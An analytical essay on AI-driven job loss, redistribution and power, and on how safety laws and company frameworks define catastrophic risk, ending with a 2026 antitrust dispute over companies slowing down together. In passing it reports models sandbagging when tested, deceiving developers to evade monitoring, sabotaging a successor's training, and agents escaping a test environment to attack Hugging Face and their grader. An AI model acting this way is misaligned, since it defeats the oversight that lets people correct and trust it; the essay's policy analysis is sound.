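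In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) objects that labour's share of income could fall a long way without approaching zero. For it to approach zero, capital would have to remain profitable no matter how much of it people had accumulated. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better hardware replaces it, and savers want a 3% return, each additional machine must earn 33% a year, however many already exist. Otherwise investment stops growing at some point, perhaps when owners receive 70% or 80% of income. This is a good reply to the prediction that owners will get everything, but a labour share of 20% would still be a disaster for families that live on wages.

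Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on 5% after tax and the government takes half, capital has to earn 10% before tax. Investors build fewer machines until it does, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. A worldwide tax doesn't prevent this, because people can still spend their money instead of investing it. The objection is strong while most people live mainly on wages. It becomes weaker as wages shrink, since a household that gets a tenth of its income from work and the rest from a dividend can accept lower pay in return for a larger dividend. (Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, but see no other way to limit inequality.)

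### How much of the profit households would need

The amounts depend on how much richer AI makes the country. Suppose national income is 100, half of it is wages, and ordinary households live on wages alone. Now suppose AI reduces wages to a tenth of national income.

| National income afterwards | Wages | Capital income | Wages to replace | Public share of capital income needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
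| 100 | 10 | 90 | 40 | 44% |
| 200 | 20 | 180 | 30 | 17% |
| 500 | 50 | 450 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, total wages are back to 50, but they may all go to a tenth of the households. The other nine tenths used to earn 45, and replacing that would take 10% of capital income. These rates come on top of existing taxes and ignore any effect on growth. Even so, a country that doubled its income could afford to keep household incomes from falling, and one that grew fivefold could do so easily.

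Households would need a larger public share to keep their portion of the economy than to keep their income. In the middle row, a 17% public share leaves households with the same 50 as before, while the owners have 150, three times what they had. Giving households half of national income again would require a 44% public share, however large the economy became. A government could therefore prevent poverty and still allow a great concentration of economic power.

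If the payments stop, household income in the middle row falls from 50 to 20. Before AI, workers could have responded with a general strike that shut down nearly the whole economy. In this scenario, their work earns only a tenth of national income, though a strike could still hurt if machines depended on some of that work. Withholding taxes wouldn't put much pressure on the state, because companies pay most of them. A boycott would have little effect, because people can no longer afford to buy much. They would still have savings, votes, lawsuits and protests, but all of these except savings depend on how other people and institutions respond.

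### Having money and having power

In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, Jess Whittlestone thinks the debate about jobs mostly misses this second problem. Basic income is meant to give people without jobs enough money to live in the present economic system, but she asks how people could have power in a society where they don't have jobs. Her essay builds on *Gradual Disempowerment* and offers only quick thoughts about an answer, but the question changes which policies look sensible.

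For example, she suggests asking whether some jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure should stay with people. This makes sense if the aim is to keep certain decisions in human hands. It would be a strange way to protect employment, because a law like this might save the jobs of a few thousand judges and power-grid operators while millions of accountants lost theirs. Proposals to share AI profits also look different when judged by what people could do if someone wanted to take their share away.

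| What people have | What it gives them | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| A yearly payment | Income | A government or company cancels it |
| Shares of their own, without votes | Income, and property they can sell | The company pays no dividends, or they have to sell |
| A public fund with board seats | Income, and some say over companies | A government uses the fund for its own purposes |
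| Jobs reserved for people | Officials who can refuse an order | AI makes the decisions and people only sign them |

Trammell and Patel argue that only redistributing capital itself would spread what they call "real power". A shareholder can go to court over stolen shares, while someone who receives a discretionary payment may have no legal claim to the next one. But a family that sells its shares to pay a hospital bill loses the income from them, and without wages it may never be able to buy them back. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that governments might have to limit how quickly people spend what they own.

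Owning shares doesn't necessarily bring control either. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the company's seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through one special share, and that a separate trust can choose most of the board. Ordinary shareholders will have the other 49.9%, so a public fund with half of the ordinary shares would have about 25% of the votes. The board seats in Sanders's bill may therefore matter as much as the size of the stake.

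Public ownership could help with safety because the fund's directors could oppose a dangerous release, but it would also give the government a financial reason to allow one. If an AI company earned $200 billion a year, a state that owned half of it could lose as much as $100 billion by halting the company's work for a year. Sanders's bill would put the stake under an independent commission modelled on the Federal Reserve. That would protect the stake from some political pressure, but a public that lived on the dividends might not want a pause.

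Reserving jobs for humans costs little and also protects people who don't hold those jobs. For example, a human officer can refuse to fire on a crowd whether or not the people in it own shares. This protection depends on the officer being able to understand the order and refuse it, and it doesn't raise anyone's income.

The distinction between money and power can also be overstated. A Financial Times column in The Irish Times argues that concentrated economic power becomes political power, and that a good part of the new wealth must be shared if democracy is to survive. A steep tax on the largest fortunes would leave their owners with less to spend on elections, even if nobody else gained any leverage. In the worked example, a 17% public share would reduce that spending power very little, while a 44% share would reduce it much more.

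### When voters can defend the payments

The best reason to think that people can keep an income without jobs is that pensioners already do. Politicians court their votes, and younger workers defend pensions that they expect to receive one day. A dividend for everyone would have even more supporters. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because the state will no longer need to reward people for working hard.

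Voters can protect a payment only if the government they elect controls the money. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected the terms set by Greece's creditors in a referendum. Within weeks the government accepted a new loan programme that included pension cuts, because it could not pay its bills otherwise. A country whose AI companies could move their investment abroad within a year might face similar pressure.

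Voters also have to value the dividend more than whatever else the money could buy. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans lost much of the payment even though the state remained a democracy. A constitutional right to the money would have made the cut harder, though courts would still have had to enforce that right.

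The proposal depends above all on soldiers, police and officials obeying the result of an election. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, expects massive redistribution if voters keep control, and thinks a very small tax would be enough to make everyone rich. But he doubts that voters would keep control once neither the economy nor the army needed them. He agrees with Nikola Jurkovic that payments to people with no leverage are charity, even when they come from a government. That is accurate for a country whose army consists of machines that obey one person, but it goes too far for a country where elections still decide who commands the army.

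Trammell and Patel also answer that power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. AI might let many more people make biological weapons, for example. They think that, with some imagination, a society could give people enough of this kind of power to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world. In a comment on the essay, Kulveit replies that such weapons endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines, and that a state would have strong reasons to control or shrink a population that could threaten it. He is right that this would be a terrible foundation for democracy. It would also require governments to let people keep a capability that AI safety researchers are trying to deny them.

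## How laws, official reports and companies draw the line

California's AI safety law can treat the risk that a model will steal $1.5 billion as catastrophic, but not the risk that workers will lose $1.5 billion in wages because of it. Most safety laws and company safety policies similarly leave job loss to labour and tax policy. Official reports include a wider range of risks, as does Anthropic's chief executive, who lists economic disruption alongside AI systems that escape control. These texts differ partly because some only describe dangers, while others require somebody to act.

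### Official research on jobs and control

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, covers labour markets and human autonomy as well as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction and the effects on jobs and autonomy as "systemic" risks, which result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy.

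The 2026 edition has a narrower scope, covering only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, but keeps labour markets. This is fairly good evidence that safety researchers don't see job loss as just a side issue. The labour chapter also covers inequality between countries, citing an estimate that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones.

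The autonomy chapter comes closest to describing the passive loss of control that worries Kulveit and colleagues, but its evidence is mostly about individuals. In one study, after several months of using AI, doctors were about 6% worse at finding tumours without it. Participants in a 2,784-person experiment were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Habits like these could weaken human oversight of important institutions, but Bengio and colleagues call such wider effects highly speculative. They cover both job loss and loss of control in their report but don't show that one leads to the other.

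Including job loss in a report is easy because the report doesn't require anyone to act on it. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they can simply say that the evidence is mixed. A law that covered job loss would have to specify who must act and when.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which provides the report's secretariat, chooses what to study but does not enforce regulations. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to reduce the chance that rapid advances in AI would take Britain and humanity by surprise. Its early plans for testing AI covered dangerous capabilities, effects on society, the security of AI systems and loss of control. When the government renamed it in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual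 abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on loss of control, so the change mainly narrowed its interest in AI's effects on society. Job loss was not a main priority before or after the change.

### California's single incident

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and most of its requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it and report serious incidents to the state. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

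The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
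- It evades the control of its developer or user.

If a bank used such a model to replace 30,000 clerks who earn $50,000 each, the clerks would lose $1.5 billion a year in wages. But future wages are not ordinarily property, although the act does include intangible property, and dismissals spread over several years are hardly a single incident. Even if a court counted the wages as property and the dismissals as one incident, the model would have done none of the three things the act lists. The act would apply if the model escaped its developer's control and stole $1.5 billion from the clerks' pension fund.

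The single-incident requirement also excludes some harm unrelated to jobs. If a model committed a hundred unrelated thefts of $20 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would reach the threshold. California's legislators probably did not think theft mattered less when it was spread across a hundred victims.

The requirement makes more sense as part of an incident-reporting system. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the report must include the incident's date. These rules don't fit a fall in demand for clerks, because nobody could date the fall or a developer's discovery of it.

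California's act also covers some early warning signs of lost control, before anyone is hurt. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A legislature could choose warning signs for job loss too, though developers might not be the best people to watch for them.

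The definition leaves out several ways of losing control that worry other writers. The act would not apply to the obedient AI in the shipping company, however little influence people had left, because that AI never evades anyone's control. The act also exempts lawful activity by the federal government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that a president could replace officials with loyal AI, and much of that might be lawful until the last moment.

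According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and is a very light-touch law that relies on transparency. SB 1047 didn't cover job loss either. From 2027, the state must review some of SB 53's definitions every year, such as that of a frontier model. The definition of catastrophic risk isn't one of them, so the annual review won't extend the act to slower kinds of harm.

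American labour law already has a separate rule for large layoffs. Under the federal WARN Act of 1988, most employers with at least 100 workers have to give 60 days' notice of them. In 2025, New York added a question about automation to its version of the form. Employers are the right people to ask, because they know whom they are dismissing. A developer may have no idea what its customers do with their staff. (An employer may not know, or may not want to say, whether AI was the reason.)

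### Europe's longer list

The European Union's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but defines it differently. The risk must be specific to the most powerful capabilities of general-purpose models, be able to spread widely, and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Mass unemployment would harm society as a whole, but it may not be "specific" to the most powerful models.

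The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the code's safety chapter and a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. The experts want the rules to apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities, and expected the rules to cover 5 to 15 companies. Job loss fits this definition poorly, because a customer-service firm can replace staff with a cheap model that is a year behind the best. It would fit much better if only the newest models could do the jobs that remained.

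The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The drafters warn that hundreds of models may pass this threshold within a few years, and suggest raising it or using other measures as well. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and an even rougher one to whether employers will use it to replace people or help them.

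According to the research centre CSET, companies that follow the Code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), these include risks to the well-being of society, and the Code's own examples include economic security and concentration of power. Developers therefore decide, at least at first, whether job loss counts as a systemic risk.

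A developer has little reason to decide that economic change from AI counts as a systemic risk. CSET notes that companies have to keep adding safeguards until every systemic risk is acceptable. Job loss is harder to safeguard against than questions about nerve gas, which a developer can train a model to refuse, because a model that helps an accountant can't easily be kept from helping the accountant's employer manage with fewer accountants.

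The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that the drafters "seesawed" over which risks to name, and that early drafts also listed infringements of fundamental rights. The final list includes manipulation, which shows that a harm doesn't have to be sudden to qualify, since a model could change many people's opinions slowly, over millions of conversations. Manipulation differs from unemployment, however, because researchers can test how good a model is at changing opinions but can't observe unemployment in the model itself.

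(Another part of the AI Act covers AI systems that employers use to hire, dismiss or monitor people. That protects workers from some unfair decisions, but it doesn't require an employer to have any workers.)

### Capability thresholds at three companies

These laws partly follow lines that companies had already drawn. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in 2023 and that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. A company that sells automation is unlikely to volunteer for a rule against replacing workers, so the laws may leave out jobs partly because they build on companies' frameworks. That is a suspicion about motives, though, and there are also better reasons for the omission.

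Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines catastrophic risk broadly, to include existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The sudden loss of most paid work could well count as such a destabilisation. But the policy's thresholds concern more specific things:

- a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
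- a model that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could sabotage them in ways that make a later global catastrophe more likely
- AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself.

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage doesn't require immediate harm. For example, an AI system might secretly alter how its successor is trained and cause a disaster only years later. But the policy still focuses on AI systems that do something wrong. If thousands of companies used obedient AI and the combined result was a catastrophe, none of the thresholds would directly cover it.

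The research threshold is partly a measure of job replacement. Anthropic will consider it met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI research makes models improve twice as fast, with two years' progress in one. Anthropic chose this threshold because rapid progress could bring the other dangers sooner, not to protect its researchers' jobs, but it shows that a company can write a threshold for replacing workers.

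At that threshold, Anthropic also recommends controls that would stop even a chief executive from secretly misusing AI. These controls address part of the danger of concentrated power, misuse by insiders, but they don't limit how rich or influential a company may become through ordinary sales.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Americans earn more than $10 trillion a year in wages, so a 3% fall would cost them more than $300 billion. But OpenAI tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. The dollar figure is a threshold for harm from these risks, so it doesn't make job loss something the company tests for.

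OpenAI also says that the harms it tracks should be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. This excludes most unemployment, on the assumption that people can repair the damage later. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people may lose the power to repair the damage while it is still building up, which would make a slow harm impossible to remedy too.

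The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also includes an exploratory approach to misaligned models that could undermine human control, but none of its capability levels concerns employment.

| Text | What brings a risk within its scope | Loss of control | Job loss and concentrated wealth |
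|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | It arises at the frontier of AI | Yes | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute, since 2025 | It is serious and affects security | Yes | Not a stated priority |
| California's SB 53 | One incident, with a listed cause and more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses | Yes, above the threshold | No |
| EU Code of Practice | It is specific to the most capable models and can spread widely | Always | Only if a developer identifies it |
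| Anthropic's policy | A model reaches a capability or a level of use | Yes | No, apart from misuse by insiders |
| OpenAI's framework | It is severe, measurable, and sudden or impossible to remedy | Partly | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A model reaches a critical capability level | Yes, partly exploratory | No |

All three companies also study the economy, but outside these frameworks. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use its model Claude, and Google has studied how people in different occupations use its products. OpenAI's GDPval test, published in 2025, compares models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. A high GDPval score is good publicity for a company, whereas a high score on a biological weapons test can delay a model's release.

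### Amodei's five kinds of risk

Amodei takes a much broader view in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay from January 2026. He imagines a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, that appears in about 2027 and can think ten times as fast as everyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes the essay at length. Amodei would worry about five things:

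1. The country might have hostile goals of its own.
2. Terrorists or other criminals might use it to cause destruction.
3. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power.
4. It might trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth.
5. Rapid change might have other effects that destabilise society.

Amodei says the economic risk could remain even if highly capable AI systems threatened no one's security. Mowshowitz thinks this separates economic risk from security risk too neatly. If such systems took part in the economy, he argues, they would soon control a growing share of its resources, which would matter more than how people divided the rest. Economic disruption would then be a form of loss of control. This argument assumes that the AI systems would keep what they earn, which Davidson doubts.

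Amodei's best-known forecast, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), is that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reports it as a prediction that half of these jobs will disappear. But AI could disrupt a trainee lawyer's job by changing most of its tasks while the trainee stayed employed. If "disrupt" means only this, the forecast is far less alarming and much harder to prove wrong.

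Amodei expects AI to differ from earlier technologies because it is improving so fast and can do so many kinds of mental work. Displaced workers may find that AI can also do the other jobs they could learn. When AI is bad at part of a job, developers can work on that weakness, so the gap may not keep people employed for long. Amodei thinks AI could surpass everyone in one or two years, but he allows up to five for the disruption because companies adopt technology slowly. The first year of that period ends in January 2027, and the employment data so far show nothing close to the loss of half of these jobs.

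Amodei's record also suggests that he is better at predicting capabilities than adoption. Early in 2025, he said AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Kahn found that this had come roughly true at Anthropic, but the share at most other businesses was about 20% to 40%. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was changing his message about jobs by May 2026. In an essay the next month, Amodei still saw a decent possibility of significant and lasting job loss but stressed that he wanted to prevent it.

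Amodei agrees with much of the intelligence curse argument about concentrated wealth, including the fear that democracy may stop working once the economy no longer needs the population. He is also "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in his own industry, which he says happened "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

To address job loss, he recommends that governments and companies collect better data on it. He wants AI developers to encourage customers to do more with the same staff instead of the same with fewer, although he concedes that any competitive developer will have to help with some of both. He thinks employers should find new roles for people whose jobs AI takes over, and that in a much richer world they might even keep paying people who no longer produce economic value. He also wants rich people to give much more away and governments to redistribute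 wealth, most obviously through progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies. He warns billionaires that if they don't support a good version of the tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

Amodei thinks these measures would mostly gain time. Mowshowitz agrees, and doubts that redistribution would restore people's leverage. In a passage reproduced on the blog cyanbane, Amodei also says that the people leading the AI boom should give away "both their wealth and their power". Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their wealth but are keeping their voting majority for now.

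### What Anthropic has committed to

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains none of these economic remedies, at least partly because it is meant for the catastrophic risks that Anthropic prioritises most. Anthropic says that it considers other risks important too, and deals with them through its rules for users and its research on society.

Amodei also keeps the two concerns apart in his proposals for governments. In June 2026, Anthropic released a draft law on testing AI together with his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only if it failed the tests for these risks. For job loss, he proposes better statistics, long-term income support, insurance for people who have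 to take lower-paid work, tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, and training grants.

He argues that it made sense to wait before making binding rules because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take, and detailed laws might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real problem. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. He thinks the evidence on hacking is now strong enough to justify binding tests, and that the evidence on biological weapons and loss of control may soon be too. By this reasoning, job loss is still mostly at the stage of gathering information.

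But Amodei also fears the economy could settle into a combination of very fast growth and very high inequality that is hard to reverse. If that is right, governments that wait for clear evidence of lasting job loss could act too late to do much about it. He proposes some incentives that governments could introduce earlier, but nothing would require them to, and none of the measures would stop a company from releasing a model.

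Including job loss in the safety policy wouldn't necessarily give workers much protection either. Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't promise to do the latter if other companies don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments. Its firmer promises are about process, such as publishing reports on the risks from its models. Under a change in April 2026, Anthropic's independent oversight trust approves the company's choice of outside reviewers for those reports, according to Anthropic's list of changes to the policy.

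Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the new version broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions, and that its basic principle is flexibility. GovAI accepts that the commitments are looser but, on balance, would rather a company be honest about its limits than make promises it won't keep. Both have a point. If a company can't promise to stop AI development on its own because of biological weapons risks, it is very unlikely to do so because of unemployment.

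SB 53 can make such promises more binding by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under the act. But Anthropic covers the act's definition of catastrophic risk in a separate document, so the broader definition in its own policy doesn't automatically become legally binding.

### Whether anyone can test for job loss

The best argument for leaving job loss out of these frameworks is that nobody can test a model for it. Before releasing a model, a developer can check whether it helps people who have basic training plan the production of a dangerous virus. If it does, the developer can add safeguards and test again. But unemployment depends on what thousands of employers and customers do after the release.

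For example, suppose a firm employs ten lawyers who only write contracts, and a model halves the time each contract takes. If the number of orders stays the same, the firm needs only five lawyers. If lower prices double the orders, it needs all ten, and if orders triple, it needs fifteen. The model would get the same score on a test of contract writing in all three cases.

The result also depends on which tasks the model takes over. Bengio and colleagues cite research finding that automating the expert parts of a job tends to open it to more people but lower its pay, while automating the simpler parts tends to raise pay and reduce the number of jobs. They warn that tests on realistic work tasks may not reliably predict changes in employment or wages, though they can give some idea of which occupations are likely to be affected.

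But tests for loss of control have serious weaknesses too. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some have deliberately scored badly when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to decide how dangerous a model must be before it requires safeguards. Anthropic can't yet specify exactly which tests would show that a model has passed the company's thresholds, so it also relies on detailed safety arguments. If companies can manage the risk of loss of control with uncertain tests and careful judgement, imperfect tests alone are a weak reason to leave out job loss.

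A bigger difference is what a company could do after a bad result. A filter against questions about making viruses inconveniences a few legitimate scientists, but one against replacing workers would have to remove much of what makes the model useful. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the same uses of AI often both raise productivity and put jobs at risk. A developer could delay the release, but that would also delay the benefits, and a rival might sell a similar model to the same employers.

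### The choice between narrow and broad definitions

Narrow definitions also limit the power of governments. Amodei wants his proposed testing system to be protected against political favouritism, which would be much harder if officials could block a model because of its economic effects. Nearly every useful model will threaten somebody's job, so a minister could ban a company's product to protect a favoured industry, or threaten a ban unless the company supported the government. With a short list of testable dangers, courts can check whether the government had good grounds for a ban.

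A narrow law is also easier to pass and obey. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and a version that made developers responsible for unemployment would have faced far more opposition. A safety advocate might reasonably prefer to pass a law on bioweapons this year than wait ten years for a much broader one.

The strongest argument against narrow definitions is that they could leave some dangers that no law covers. An unemployment office can help the clerks the bank dismissed, but it has no authority to investigate whether the bank's directors still understand the decisions that AI makes for them. A safety regulator won't investigate that either if the AI follows instructions and no single incident reaches the threshold. Gradual disempowerment, if it happens, could consist entirely of changes that each agency considers another agency's responsibility.

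Legal definitions can also steer research, much as Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that definitions of "safety" do. Once a law defines "catastrophic risk" as sudden events that kill a particular number of people, companies hire people to study those events and publish reports about them. California probably chose SB 53's definition for practical reasons, but it could affect research budgets just as if the state had judged job loss unimportant.

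Disclosure could narrow the gap without giving anyone the power to ban a model for its economic effects. A law like SB 53 could require large developers to publish regular figures on which occupations use their models and how often people let the models complete whole tasks without checking the work. Anthropic already publishes some such figures voluntarily. Developers wouldn't have to predict unemployment or prove what caused it, and labour agencies could compare the figures with hiring and pay records that only they have. If the figures showed that companies had stopped checking what AI decided for them, a safety regulator would have a reason to investigate too.

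## The 2026 dispute over AI companies slowing down together

California's act and Europe's code set duties for each AI company separately. In September 2026, the heads of four rival companies said they should slow down together, and within a week some of their customers had sued them over the proposal. A joint slowdown would give researchers more time to work on misalignment. It would also let some of the industry's richest companies compete less on the model quality their customers pay for.

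### From an escape to a lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents escaped their closed test environment, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. OpenAI paused some of its training and slowed other work.

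In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports him saying that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

Anthropic's chief executive published an essay on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though not stop training them. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

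1. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second step could be illegal because it requires competitors to agree on how hard to compete. Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the essay the same day. Altman added that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. He may have meant only admitting evaluators, which OpenAI also promised to do and which requires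 no agreement between rivals.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. As evidence that the plan predated the essay, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

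President Trump rejected the slowdown. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the voluntary accord he signed with AI companies on 29 September commits them to work with outside auditors, who report to a committee of each company's board. The accord doesn't limit the pace of development, but the signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards. The White House has therefore encouraged rivals to talk but hasn't said what they may agree on.

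The suit has since moved forward only on procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants, and a judge refused in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement, and three executives praising a rival's essay is thin evidence that they did. The plaintiffs would have a much better case if they found private messages about release dates, or a delay that made no business sense unless the other companies were delaying too.

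Also in November, four nonprofit groups asked a state court to stop these companies and Meta from developing or releasing new models, as Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports. This suit is separate from the one alleging that the companies agreed to slow down.

### Why the same agreement can protect people and restrict competition

Suppose two companies each have a new model ready in March, and they agree to test for six more months and release in September. A company that waited alone would lose customers to its rival. The agreement removes that risk, so both can run the tests. But the same risk would have pushed them to improve their products and cut prices. Even if everyone involved cares only about safety, subscribers spend six months paying the old price for the old model, while both companies save what they would have spent on competing.

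American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal without asking what good they might do. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the effects on competition. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that plaintiffs could describe a pacing agreement as a restriction of output or innovation.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because the law assumes that competition is good, and only Congress can make exceptions. The subscribers' complaint uses almost the same reasoning. (The engineers' ban covered every project, however simple, and had no end date. A six-month delay tied to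 a particular test would be much narrower, but a court might still refuse to weigh safety against competition.)

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November, collects antitrust experts' anonymous answers on whether such cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the government's antitrust agencies would be useful. One expert said that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the panel and gives no count of the answers, so they are informed opinion and can't be treated as a survey of the profession.

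Current and former officials gave similar answers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head offered to meet any company with a concern.

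The Justice Department can use a guidance letter to tell companies what it intends to do, but the letter doesn't stop subscribers from suing. Only Congress could remove that risk, and Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad one.

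### Who gains from licences, limits on open models and a slower pace

People suspected AI companies of wanting regulation for commercial reasons before this dispute. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulation of their industry. He argued that if their warnings persuaded governments to restrict open models, a few companies would control AI, which would itself be a catastrophe for democracy and cultural diversity. Meta was giving away its models at the time, so it too had a commercial interest, in opposing such restrictions. LeCun's argument still deserves an answer, which depends on the measure being considered.

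A licence requires a developer to satisfy a regulator before it trains or releases a powerful model. This could keep a careless company from releasing a dangerous system, but much of the cost is the same for large and small companies. If the tests and lawyers cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it on them, while one with $50 million spends 40%. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei responds that Anthropic tries to favour smaller competitors and that many of the rules it supports exempt them. Exemptions solve most of the cost problem as long as small companies can't build dangerous models, but someday they will be able to if training keeps getting cheaper.

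Limits on open-weight models are harder to make fair to competitors. They would stop developers from releasing dangerous models that can never be recalled, but they would also remove a cheap alternative that holds prices down and lets customers leave a supplier. Exempting small developers would not help much, because anyone can copy a small developer's open model.

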